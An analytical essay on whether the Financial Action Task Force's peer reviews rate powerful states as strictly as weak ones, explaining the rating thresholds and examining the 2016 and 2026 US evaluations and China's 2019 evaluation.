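# Whether international peer review treats powerful states as strictly as weak ones

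## How peer reviews rate states, and what equal strictness would mean

International peer review is a way of checking whether governments keep rules they have agreed to. Officials from several member states examine another member's laws and practice, usually with help from a permanent secretariat, and report to the whole membership. Governments review one another this way on money laundering, foreign bribery and human rights. They also do so under the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds whose participating governments decide by consensus. Some reviews end in advice, while others can end in a penalty, such as a place on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of the country.

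Peer review has an obvious weakness, which is that reviewers come from governments that trade with the state under review, rely on it for defence or loans, or expect its officials to review them in turn. A great power has far more to offer or threaten than a small state does. Whether great powers in fact get gentler treatment is an empirical question. The answer matters for proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence, because most developers of the most capable AI models work in the United States and China.

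### The steps of a FATF evaluation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It publishes its ratings and the numerical thresholds at which bad ratings lead to penalties, so outsiders can compare how it treats different states. Its standards consist of 40 Recommendations, and over 200 countries and jurisdictions had committed to them, according to an April 2022 FATF summary. FATF evaluates its own members, and regional bodies evaluate most of the rest. In its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, FATF asks the regional bodies to use the same or similar procedures.

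FATF calls its form of peer review a mutual evaluation. *Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG* (FATF, 2024) sets out the rules. AML/CFT/CPF refers to action against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, and the ICRG is a review group described below. FATF adopted the Procedures in March 2022 and began to apply them in 2024, with its fifth round of evaluations. It amended them again in June 2026, according to their publication page (FATF, 2022). The current thresholds given below are from the October 2024 edition.

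Work on a review starts at least six months before the assessors visit the country. Under the fourth-round procedures of FATF (2019), the team has at least four assessors volunteered by their countries, and it must include a legal, a law-enforcement and a financial expert. Other governments may submit information on the country's risks and how well it answers requests for help. The assessors read the country's laws before travelling there to meet its authorities and businesses.

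In the April 2022 edition of the Procedures, FATF (2022) required the assessed state to show that it complies and that its system works. A government that cannot produce case files and statistics may therefore score badly even where its police do good work. This puts poor administrations at a disadvantage even if assessors show no favouritism.

After the visit, the assessors write a draft and the country comments on it. A second draft goes to outside reviewers, who have three weeks to look for errors and for inconsistencies with earlier FATF reports. The assessors must answer the reviewers' substantive comments but need not accept them. The assessors and the country then meet in person to settle what disagreements they can, at least nine weeks before the plenary (the meeting of all members, held three times a year). Six weeks before the plenary, the revised draft goes to every delegation.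 A working group selects the key issues, usually five and at most seven, and the plenary spends three to four hours on the report.

The plenary can order changes to the assessors' draft only by consensus, so the draft stands if members disagree. A powerful state therefore needs the other members' agreement to raise its rating, and its rivals need the same agreement to lower it. Because changes are hard to win at this stage, a state that wants kinder ratings does better to press its case earlier, in written comments and at the face-to-face meeting, where the public cannot watch.

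Once adopted, the text is a report of FATF as a whole. In a final check before publication, members and other participating bodies have two weeks to report serious problems of quality or consistency, and a concern goes further only if two or more of them raise it. FATF adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye at its June 2026 plenary and scheduled their publication for September and October, after this check (FATF 2026).

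### Two kinds of rating

A mutual evaluation produces two sets of grades. One is for technical compliance, which means whether the state has the necessary laws, regulations and institutions. Assessors rate the state on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The threshold that matters for penalties is between largely and partially compliant.

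To rate effectiveness, assessors ask whether the system works. FATF defines 11 Immediate Outcomes, results that a sound system should achieve, such as stopping people who build weapons of mass destruction from raising and moving money. *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*, a guide from the Isle of Man regulator GSC, reproduces the rating scale. A high rating means that the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements. Substantial means to a large extent, with moderate improvements needed. Moderate sounds milder than the finding it describes, because it means that the country achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements. Low, in FinIntegrity's wording, means that the country does not achieve the outcome or achieves it to a negligible extent.

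The two sets of grades can differ widely. A country can be rated compliant for making money laundering a crime and still get a low rating for prosecuting it. The effectiveness ratings also leave more room for judgement. Assessors can check a statute against the text of a Recommendation clause by clause, but deciding whether a country achieves an outcome "to some extent" or "to a large extent" requires them to weigh statistics, cases and interviews, and two honest teams could disagree. If political pressure affects ratings at all, it is more likely to affect the effectiveness ratings.

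### Follow-up and Key Recommended Actions

Along with the report, the plenary adopts a list of Key Recommended Actions, the changes that FATF considers most important. FATF normally allows no more than two or three for each Immediate Outcome, and ties them mainly to outcomes rated moderate or low. The country has three years to complete them. Progress on each action is rated as fully addressed, largely addressed, partly addressed or not addressed. To meet the deadline, the country must have every action rated as fully or largely addressed.

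Most countries work through their list on one of two ordinary tracks. The default is regular follow-up, which FATF calls a light-touch process. After three years the country reports on its own progress. Other members receive the report for information, and discuss it more closely if the country admits that some actions are unfinished. Enhanced follow-up is for countries whose systems need major improvements. On this track, experts from other member governments analyse what the country claims to have done.

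A country goes into enhanced follow-up if it has any one of the following:

- five or more partially compliant ratings;
- one or more non-compliant ratings;
- a partially compliant rating on Recommendation 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 or 20;
- a moderate rating on six or more outcomes;
- a low rating on one or more outcomes.

These limits are much tighter than those of the fourth round. In that round, any one of four results was enough: eight or more ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant, one such rating on Recommendation 3, 5, 10, 11 or 20, seven outcomes rated moderate or low, or four rated low. FATF still applies the fourth-round procedures to countries in follow-up from that round, so anyone comparing two countries has to check first which rules applied to each.

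Enhanced follow-up, which press accounts sometimes confuse with the grey list, begins without a public warning. If a country misses the three-year deadline, under FATF's rules a high-level mission visits its ministers within six months of the plenary's adoption of the follow-up report. If the mission finds too little political commitment, or if actions are still incomplete at the next report, FATF issues a formal statement that the member is insufficiently in compliance. The plenary may then ask FATF's president to raise the question of suspending or ending the country's membership. If a government repeals or severely weakens an important law after its review, the plenary may also require a new report on the Recommendation concerned before the next evaluation.

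### The referral test

Countries whose systems need fundamental improvements go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF body that prepares public listings. A country goes there if it meets any one of four numerical criteria. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the fourth-round criteria, one of which was weak technical ratings on at least 20 Recommendations, half of the total. For the fifth round, FATF lowered that number to 15 and left the other three criteria unchanged.

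The six Recommendations that each have their own criterion cover basic measures. Countries must criminalize money laundering (Recommendation 3) and terrorist financing (5), freeze terrorists' assets (6), and require banks to identify their customers (10), keep records (11) and report suspicious transactions (20).

Norland, an invented country, illustrates the arithmetic. Its assessors find it compliant on 9 Recommendations, largely compliant on 15, partially compliant on 14 and non-compliant on 2. Its weak ratings include two of the six basic Recommendations, 6 and 10. It has ten moderate ratings and one low rating for effectiveness.

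| Criterion | Fourth round | Fifth round | Norland | Met under fifth-round rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially or non-compliant | 20 or more | 15 or more | 16 | Yes |
| Such ratings among Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20 | 3 or more | 3 or more | 2 | No |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low | the same | 11, of which 1 low | No |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 or more | 6 or more | 1 | No |

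Norland goes to the review group on the first criterion alone. Under the fourth-round rules, its 16 weak ratings would have been four below the threshold, so it would have gone into enhanced follow-up instead.

Small changes in the ratings have large effects near these thresholds. Suppose Norland's diplomats persuade the assessors to raise its ratings on any two Recommendations, however minor, from partially compliant to largely compliant. The count falls to 14, and Norland avoids referral without any change in its banks or police. Norland also achieves no outcome beyond "some extent", but it meets neither effectiveness criterion for referral because only one rating is low. If one more outcome rating fell from moderate to low, Norland would qualify for referral regardless of its laws.

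A country can also come before the review group regardless of how it does on the numerical test. Any delegation from FATF or a regional body may nominate a country based on direct and specific knowledge, for instance that it consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators. The group then makes a recommendation and the plenary decides.

### From referral to the public lists

Referral opens an observation period, generally of 12 months, in which the country works on its Key Recommended Actions before any listing. A separate rule, which FATF revised in 2024, determines which referred countries the group reviews first. At the end of the observation period, a regional panel of member governments, called a Joint Group, examines the results. If the country has fully or largely addressed every action, it leaves the process without being named publicly. Otherwise, the panel draws up a revised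 plan with deadlines, and FATF asks the country's leaders for a political commitment to it. FATF names the country publicly once the plenary adopts the plan.

FATF does that public naming through its grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". It describes the listed countries as actively working with it to fix strategic deficiencies under an agreed action plan. In June 2026 it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia after on-site visits.

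The black list, officially "jurisdictions subject to a call for action", is for more serious cases. When a country refuses to commit to its plan or makes too little progress, FATF's rules provide for a separate statement asking governments to have their banks examine business with that country more closely. If the failure continues, FATF may call for countermeasures. FATF attaches no such instruction to a first grey listing.

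Consensus works differently in listing decisions than in evaluation reports. FATF adopts every public statement by consensus, and when members cannot agree in the ICRG process, the status quo continues. Disagreement therefore keeps an unlisted country off the list and a listed country on it. A state with influential allies benefits most from their support before it is first listed.

Most countries that reach formal review end up on a list. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, repeats FATF's count that by October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions, publicly identified 112 of them (about four in five), and later removed 85. The figures mix several generations of rules, so they do not give Norland's odds of being listed, but they suggest that much of the contest over listing takes place earlier, over the ratings.

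### What equal strictness requires

FATF names "a level playing field" and "equality of treatment" among the aims of its fourth-round procedures, and it kept both in the fifth. Neither phrase is precise enough to test. Equal strictness can be defined more narrowly to mean that the same facts earn the same rating, and the same rating brings the same consequence, for every state. Under this definition, it can fail in the wording of the standard, in the rating reviewers give for the facts, or in the consequence members attach to the rating.

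Unequal strictness is hardest to see in the wording of the rules. A rule can apply to every state in identical terms and still suit some better than others because of what it counts. Recommendations 24 and 25 require governments to know who really owns or controls companies and trusts (their "beneficial owners"). Neither is among the six Recommendations that have their own criterion for referral. So a rich financial centre with anonymous companies and otherwise good laws gets only two low ratings out of 40 and stays far from referral, while a poor country with many modest gaps reaches the threshold of 15.

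A reasonable defence of this choice is that the rules requiring a money-laundering offence, customer records and reports of suspicious transactions deserve special weight, because investigators have nothing to work with without them. The objection is that one large weakness in a major financial centre may let through more criminal money than a dozen in a small one, yet the referral test counts weaknesses without considering how much money flows through them. Both arguments concern what the rule should be, and reviewers could apply the existing rule honestly without settling either.

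Unequal ratings are closer to what people usually mean by bias. Assessors find the same gap in two countries but rate one moderate and the other low. Detecting this requires finding reports that describe similar facts but give different grades. Such comparisons are hard because FATF tells assessors to weigh each country's own risks. The same lapse in supervising casinos is serious where casinos are a large industry and trivial where there are none. Different grades are therefore evidence of bias only if differences in risk don't explain them.

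Consequences are the easiest part to check, because much of the process uses fixed numerical thresholds and the Procedures require the plenary to refer a country that meets the test. Governments have more discretion over severe measures and nominations. Under FATF's rules, the plenary "may" raise the possibility of suspension and "may" call for countermeasures, and a nomination happens only if one government is willing to name another. Members can spare a powerful state these optional steps without breaking any rule, whereas failing to apply a required consequence is a breach that anyone can point to.

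FATF also deliberately favours some weak states, which is unequal treatment by the narrow definition. Countries on the United Nations list of least developed countries get a two-year observation period when they come under active review, unless the review group agrees by consensus to apply the usual 12 months.

The same penalty also hurts a small economy more than a large one, and reviewers can't change that. FATF intends public warnings to press countries to reform "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". That pressure depends on how easily the rest of the world can do without the country. A foreign bank can drop its few clients in a small state with little loss, and the state may then struggle to pay for imports. Hardly any international bank could drop the United States. The review process is also a burden. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, points out that in smaller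 administrations the officials who write the progress reports are often the same people who must carry out the reforms. Even a perfectly even-handed FATF would therefore hurt weak states more, and strong states would have less reason to fear it.

### Why few penalties for strong states do not prove bias

Strong states are rarely penalised, but this alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because they may comply better. They can pay for specialist prosecutors, bank supervisors and lawyers to draft compliant statutes, and they can often fix urgent deficiencies within a one-year observation period.

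Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 20 strong states and 100 weak ones, 2 of the strong and 60 of the weak actually fail the referral test. An unbiased body would refer 10 per cent of the strong states and 60 per cent of the weak, a sixfold difference without any favouritism. If the body shielded one of the two failing strong states, the rates would be 5 and 60 per cent. An observer who saw only those two rates could not tell how much of the gap came from real differences and how much from protection. The bias consists of one missing referral, which only an examination of that state's file would reveal.

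AML Intelligence reported that 43 per cent of FATF countries received ratings of high or substantial effectiveness in the fourth round, against 14 per cent of the regional bodies' member countries, many of which have little administrative capacity. If those ratings are accurate, an even-handed FATF would list far more countries from the regional bodies. But the ratings come from peer review. If assessors were lenient with strong states, that leniency raised the 43 per cent figure, so the figure cannot show that the assessors were even-handed.

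Individual cases provide better evidence. Someone outside the review can compare a state's rating with facts they can establish themselves, such as whether a law was in force on a given date. They can assess the consequences by looking at what the other members did after a state crossed a published threshold or missed a deadline.

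## The United States under FATF review, 2016 to 2026

The United States helped found FATF in 1989 and issues the world's main reserve currency, so it has more influence over other members than almost any other state does. FATF published full evaluations of the United States on 1 December 2016 and 1 December 2026. Between the two, the country set up a national database of company owners and then exempted nearly every company from reporting to it. The dates of these changes are public, so anyone can check how closely FATF's ratings followed them.

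### The 2016 evaluation

FATF carried out the earlier review with the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body. In *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), FATF praised federal investigators and prosecutors, who were winning more than 1,200 money laundering convictions a year and had confiscated over $4.4 billion in 2014. It rated four of the 11 outcomes high, including those on terrorist financing, and four substantial.

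The assessors were much harsher about two gaps in the law. The first kept investigators from finding out promptly who really owned a company. The second left lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies for clients with few duties under money-laundering law. Each gap made the other worse, because a criminal could move money through a company whose owner no authority had on record, and the lawyer who formed it often had no duty to ask who that owner was.

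On technical compliance, FATF rated the United States compliant on 9 Recommendations, largely compliant on 21, partially compliant on 6 and non-compliant on 4. The four non-compliant ratings were for Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, and Recommendations 22, 23 and 28, which cover non-financial businesses and professions. On effectiveness, FATF gave one low rating, for company ownership, and two moderate ones, for supervision and for the precautions that businesses take. The ten partially compliant and non-compliant ratings put the United States above the fourth-round threshold of eight for enhanced follow-up.

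### Company ownership rules between the two reviews

The first American improvement on company ownership was a 2016 rule requiring banks to identify the people behind companies that open accounts. The rule came from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. The American Bankers Association's magazine reported in *FATF Upgrades Assessment of U.S. Regarding Beneficial Ownership Framework* (2020) that FATF had raised a U.S. rating to largely compliant because of the rule. FATF still listed the lack of a national registry as a deficiency.

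That upgrade was probably to Recommendation 10, on customer checks, because Recommendation 24 was rated non-compliant until 2024. This fits the fall in partially compliant ratings from six to five between 2016 and March 2024, which suggests one upgrade apart from Recommendation 24.

Congress went further in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. Reporting began on 1 January 2024. On 26 March, FATF announced in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) that it had raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant. Companies that already existed had until 1 January 2025 to file, as the bankers' magazine noted in *U.S. receives upgraded rating for beneficial ownership information reporting* (2024), so the database was still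 largely empty. The upgrade was less generous than this suggests, because technical compliance is about the law, which was in force. FATF did not re-rate effectiveness, so the low rating from 2016 remained.

A series of court decisions unsettled the law's reporting rules before the January 2025 deadline, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). In March 2025, under a new administration, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, including those owned by foreigners. Foreign companies registered there still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made these exemptions permanent and announced that it would delete the data it already held on Americans, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial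 Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies*.

Before the interim rule, domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to FinCEN's final rule, which Pycraft (2026) quotes in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a post on his blog about offshore finance. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, says in *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* that the administration exempted 99.98 per cent of covered entities.

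The 2024 follow-up report had left FATF's next check to the fifth-round evaluation. The United States therefore kept its "largely compliant" rating for about 19 months after the American rules behind it had ended, until the plenary adopted the new evaluation. FATF's current rules allow an early report after such a change, but one would have achieved little here, because preparations for the new evaluation had to begin during 2025 anyway. Still, foreign banks that relied on FATF's published ratings during those months were misinformed about American law.

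FATF's leadership was also restrained in public. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, spoke to Reuters in September 2025, six months after the United States had exempted its domestic companies from ownership reporting. In the interview, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025), she called shell companies the "getaway car" of crime and promised that assessors would look hard at whether ownership rules worked. But when asked about growing polarisation between countries, she said FATF had seen no drop in its members' commitment that year.

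### The evaluation published in December 2026

FATF carried out the new evaluation with the Asia/Pacific Group and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, and it covers the measures in place when assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). The plenary adopted the evaluation at its 28 to 30 October meeting, The Tribune reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

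The overall verdict was favourable. FATF called the American system "mature and highly capable" but warned of "longstanding gaps", according to Jarvis (2026) in Law360, a legal news service. The United States received high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and compliant or largely compliant ratings on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported some of the evidence behind these ratings. From 2021 to 2025, American authorities convicted 6,441 people of money laundering under the six main federal laws, recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets and returned about $5 billion to victims. They also won 104 convictions for financing terrorism.

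The assessors again gave the United States a low rating on company ownership. Pycraft, who cites the report by page, says they compared an estimated 11,667 foreign companies that would report each year with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. That is about one company for every 2,700, although the first figure is yearly and the second is a total. The assessors also noted that FinCEN does not check the information it receives and that state registries generally do not collect ownership details. Investigators could identify owners in complex cases, but they had to piece the information together each time. On technical compliance, the rating for Recommendation 24 fell from largely to partially compliant. Recommendation 25, on trusts, was rated partially compliant, as in 2016.

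The second low rating was for supervision of the non-financial professions. Lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and company service providers were still outside comprehensive money-laundering rules, much as they had been ten years earlier. The apparent decline from 2016, when only company ownership was rated low, is partly because FATF redrew its outcomes for the fifth round. It now rates supervision of these professions separately. Previously it rated them together with banks, so good supervision of banks could raise the rating.

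FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to complete a list of Key Recommended Actions. It did not put the United States on the grey list, although the headline of one Turkish news report, *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*, described enhanced follow-up as "increased monitoring", the grey list's official name.

### Both sets of ratings under the referral test

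The table compares the American ratings with the four referral criteria, any one of which is enough.

| Criterion | Limit in 2016 | US in 2016 | Limit in 2026 | US in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially or non-compliant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Such ratings among the six core Recommendations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or fewer (inferred) |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9, at least 2 of them low | 3, of which 1 low | 9, at least 2 of them low | 2, both low |
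| Outcomes rated low | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

In 2016 the United States was one rating away from referral. FATF rated it partially compliant on two of the six core Recommendations, 10 (identifying customers) and 20 (reporting suspicious transactions). It was compliant on Recommendation 5 (the terrorist financing offence) and largely compliant on Recommendations 3 (the money laundering offence), 6 (freezing terrorists' assets) and 11 (record keeping). A partially compliant rating on any one of those four would have met the test. The United States was far from meeting the other three criteria. It had ten weak ratings, half the number needed for referral, and six more outcomes would have had to fall to moderate or below, one of them to low.

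The United States has ten weak ratings for 2026, five short of the new, lower limit of 15. Its outcome ratings are further from meeting the criteria. It has the two low ratings that the third criterion requires, but seven of its nine good ratings would have to drop for it to reach the required total of nine weak ones. The last criterion would require four more low ratings.

The headline totals do not show how many of the ten weak ratings are on core Recommendations. FATF must refer any country with three or more weak core ratings, but it chose enhanced follow-up for the United States, so the number should be two or fewer. This inference assumes that FATF followed its own rule, so it is not evidence that FATF did. The full list of ratings would show the actual number.

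FATF's other reviews in 2026 suggest that it applied the limits for enhanced follow-up as written. Türkiye had almost the opposite profile to the United States but also went into enhanced follow-up. It met 38 of the 40 Recommendations but received moderate ratings on eight outcomes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. Canada, the United States' smaller neighbour, remained on the lighter track. It received four partially compliant ratings, five moderate outcomes and nothing worse, according to The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). One more rating of either kind would have put Canada into enhanced follow-up too.

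### Why the United States avoided referral

The structure of the test explains most of the result. Five Recommendations (22, 23, 24, 25 and 28) and two outcomes deal with company ownership and the non-financial professions, and none of the five is a core Recommendation. A country with the worst rating on all seven and good ratings elsewhere would have five weak technical ratings against a limit of 15, and two low outcomes against a limit of six. A country whose whole system is weak is more likely to reach those limits. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune, which is an average of about nine out of 11 per country.

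The report also does not read as though the assessors were trying to protect Washington. They gave both weak areas the lowest grade. They wrote that the government had narrowed its reporting rules without a clear justification based on risk, and asked it to "remove the exemption for reporting on US persons", which the administration had made permanent two months before the plenary. A footnote records the August rule and the planned deletion of data, although both came after the assessors' visit. The United States had ample opportunity to object to this language before the report was adopted, and the published version contains it.

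A few months earlier, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had reached a similar view. It found the United States only partially compliant with its obligations on the availability of ownership information, as Pinner (2026) reported in *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*. That review concerned tax, and its main criticism was of how American tax filings define an owner, so it did not cover the same facts. Still, it makes it less likely that FATF's criticism was an outlier.

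It is reasonable to suspect that the assessors were lenient on Recommendation 24. The partially compliant rating means moderate shortcomings on FATF's scale, while non-compliant means major ones. It is odd to call a reporting system that exempts nearly every company only moderately deficient, particularly when the assessors gave the corresponding outcome the lowest grade. The best defence of the rating is that Recommendation 24 covers more than a central database, and that American law had improved since 2016. Banks now had to identify the owners of their corporate customers, and some foreign companies still had to file. Leniency here could not have kept the United States off the list, because the referral test counts partially compliant and non-compliant ratings alike.

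Generosity is more likely to appear in the strong ratings for effectiveness, since they leave the most room for judgement. The 6,441 convictions come to about 1,290 a year, close to the rate FATF reported in 2016. Asset recoveries averaged $3.6 billion a year, less than the $4.4 billion confiscated in 2014, although the two figures may not count the same things. These totals are large by any country's standard, but they do not measure what share of the problem the authorities are reaching, and FATF describes the American environment for illicit finance as one of the largest and most complex in the world.

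Individual cases can also be read in two ways. The report cites TD Bank, which handled more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting the suspicious activity in time. The bank eventually paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. The penalties are evidence of forceful prosecution, but the amount laundered suggests that earlier supervision missed a great deal.

The high rating for sanctions against weapons proliferation raises a similar question. Ham Ji-ha (2026) reported for Voice of America's Korean service that the Treasury opened 68 investigations into possible breaches of North Korea sanctions by financial institutions between 2021 and 2025. Seven ended in settlements, 24 in warning letters and 22 in no action, and penalties came to about $7.5 million. The authorities froze about $21 million in North Korean assets. For comparison, one American, Christina Chapman, helped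 North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at more than 300 US companies in a scheme that earned over $17 million. A sceptic could say that this is weak evidence for the best possible grade. A defender would answer that sanctions are meant to keep North Korean money out of American banks, so where they succeed there is little left to freeze, and could add that a US court sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

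The sceptic has a stronger argument about timing. Four of the five years in these statistics fell before the change of administration in January 2025. The FACT Coalition says experts have since seen a sharp decline in financial crime enforcement and a rise in presidential pardons for related offences. If this is right, the 2026 ratings partly describe a system that was already weakening when the assessors arrived. Any review that relies on several years of cases has this lag, so it is not in itself favouritism, but it does help a country whose performance has recently got worse.

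Generosity could explain why the United States escaped referral in 2026 only if the assessors had inflated seven effectiveness ratings or five technical ones. Doubts about two or three of the strong ratings would leave the total far short of that. The exception is the core Recommendations, where a single rating may decide the outcome, as it did in 2016. The United States fell short on two of the six that year, the most it could have without being referred, which may raise suspicion that the assessors were lenient. This is easy to test, because the ratings in question mostly concern what American statutes required at the time. A lawyer could compare the 2016 findings on Recommendations 3, 6 and 11 with those in other countries' reports. Unless that comparison shows a clear discrepancy, the better explanation for both years is that the United States had too few low ratings to be referred.

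This moves the question of fairness from the assessors to the rules, which take no account of scale. The United States received more than 5 million filings to form companies in 2025, according to figures FATF released with the report. Weighting the test by harm would be difficult, however. A 2023 study by Moody's, a credit rating firm, looked for signs of shell companies among 472 million registered businesses and found by far the most warning signs in the United Kingdom, according to BNN Bloomberg. Yet the FACT Coalition holds up the United Kingdom as a model for verifying ownership data. An open register may simply make a country's suspicious companies easier to find. Members would first have to agree on a measure of harm, and the countries with the largest financial centres would have the most to lose.

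Members could still have bypassed the arithmetic by nominating the United States for review. Before the results, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* (2026) asked whether the United States would ever be grey-listed. The October plenary added no country to the grey list, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. A nomination would have been hard to justify on the usual ground, refusal to help foreign investigators, because FATF had rated American cooperation substantial in 2016.

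### The American response

The Treasury announced the report's adoption on 6 November 2026, 25 days before the public could read it. According to Pycraft, the announcement's headline said FATF had recognized the American system as effective. Nine good ratings out of 11 support that description, and Thomson later called the system strong and in many respects world-leading. He also urged the United States to close the gaps that let owners hide behind companies.

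The Treasury moved in the other direction that autumn. FinCEN had asked the National Archives for authority to delete the ownership reports of companies that were now exempt, citing privacy, information security and public trust. Public comment closed on 30 November, the day before FATF published its findings. On 17 November FinCEN also proposed to write into its rules an existing relief that spares banks from collecting ownership information again each time the same company opens another account. The law firm WilmerHale welcomed this change in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) and saw little value in the repeated collection. The proposal is modest, but bank records are one of the main sources of ownership information investigators have left now that domestic companies are exempt from the database.

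Before the report came out, the FACT Coalition credited the United States with progress since 2016, including the Corporate Transparency Act, but warned that the government risked backsliding. It pointed to investment advisers, most of whom remained outside the rules, and to a Texas court decision that had halted new reporting on home sales. It also said the United States was the only G20 country without money-laundering protections for its real estate sectors. The coalition expected that a poor evaluation could damage American credibility and make transactions through the US financial system more expensive. FATF's ratings on ownership and the professions supported much of the criticism. The predicted harm is less certain, because enhanced follow-up does not call for foreign banks to treat American clients differently.

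The administration's policy is now the opposite of what FATF asks for. To complete the action on company ownership, the United States must make ownership information on domestic companies available to federal authorities and end the exemption for Americans. The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, so a later administration could in principle restore reporting through a new FinCEN rule. If FinCEN has deleted the 15 million reports by then, companies would have to file them again. If the United States does nothing for three years, the next step under FATF's procedures is a high-level mission to Washington.

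## China's FATF evaluation of 2019 and its follow-up

China came closer to referral in 2019 than the United States did in 2026. On two of the four criteria, one lower rating would have sent China to the group that prepares FATF's listings. On the other two, it had a margin of two ratings. Because a small favour from the assessors could have decided the outcome, the individual ratings need closer attention than the American ones did.

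### What the assessors found

Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the evaluation. FATF adopted their report in February 2019 and published it on 17 April, as it announced in *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2019). FATF expected the IMF or the World Bank, rather than the usual team from member governments, to lead five or six evaluations in the fourth round. Each of these needed the consent of the country concerned, and the FATF plenary still had to approve the results. IMF staff have one less motive for leniency because they need not worry that Chinese officials will evaluate their home countries next, although China is an IMF member and has a say in running it.

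The team visited China from 9 to 27 July 2018. The evaluation did not cover Hong Kong or Macau. The executive summary of FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019) gives China substantial ratings for three outcomes: understanding risks and coordinating policy, confiscating criminal assets, and investigating terrorist financing. A joint body of 23 government departments had coordinated policy since 2002. Courts routinely confiscated criminal proceeds, and could do so without a conviction if the offender had fled the country or died. Between 2014 and 2016 China recovered 8.64 billion yuan from more than 90 countries. Prosecutions and convictions for terrorist financing had risen since a 2015 counter-terrorism law, although the increase does not show that courts were convicting the right people.

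The assessors gave four outcomes the lowest rating, including the one on company ownership. Anyone could look up a company's registered details online, but criminals could evade the rules by registering a company in someone else's name, and the authorities had no dependable way to find the real owner quickly.

The second low rating was for the precautions businesses take. Banks knew their legal duties but judged risks poorly. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents generally took no precautions, and non-financial businesses reported almost no suspicious transactions. The rules also required no special checks on Chinese politicians and officials. The assessors considered this a notable gap in a country where corruption is a major source of criminal money and state-owned companies dominate the economy.

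The other two low ratings concerned targeted financial sanctions, one for those on terrorism and the other for those on weapons proliferation. These sanctions require a country to freeze the assets of people and organisations on United Nations lists. China's freezing orders did not bind everyone, cover every kind of asset or take effect without delay. The authorities also gave the assessors too little information to show that China was applying the Iran-related sanctions at all. Sanctions are a sensitive subject for Beijing, and a team that wanted to please it would have been tempted to soften these findings.

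The assessors gave supervision a moderate rating, although they called the central bank's fines neither effective nor dissuasive. The fines averaged about 41 million yuan (roughly $6 million) a year, while Chinese banks held assets of about 252 trillion yuan. That is about 16 yuan in annual fines for every 100 million yuan of assets.

### China's margin under the referral test

On technical compliance, FATF rated China compliant on 7 Recommendations, largely compliant on 15, partially compliant on 12 and non-compliant on 6. On effectiveness, it gave 3 substantial, 4 moderate and 4 low ratings, and no high ones. The table compares these totals with the fourth-round criteria.

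| Criterion | Limit in 2019 | China in 2019 | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially or non-compliant | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Such ratings among the six core Recommendations | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9, at least 2 of them low | 8, of which 4 low | 1 |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 | 4 | 2 |

These totals come from the ratings table in the report. FATF's web page announcing the report shows better ratings for Recommendations 22 to 25, all of which the report rates non-compliant. The web page appears to be wrong, because FATF's later follow-up totals agree with the report.

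FATF placed China on enhanced follow-up. China met all four criteria for it, and one would have been enough. The non-compliant ratings also look consistent with the American ones. FATF rated China non-compliant on the same four Recommendations as it had the United States in 2016, and on two others, Recommendation 7 (proliferation sanctions) and Recommendation 25 (trusts).

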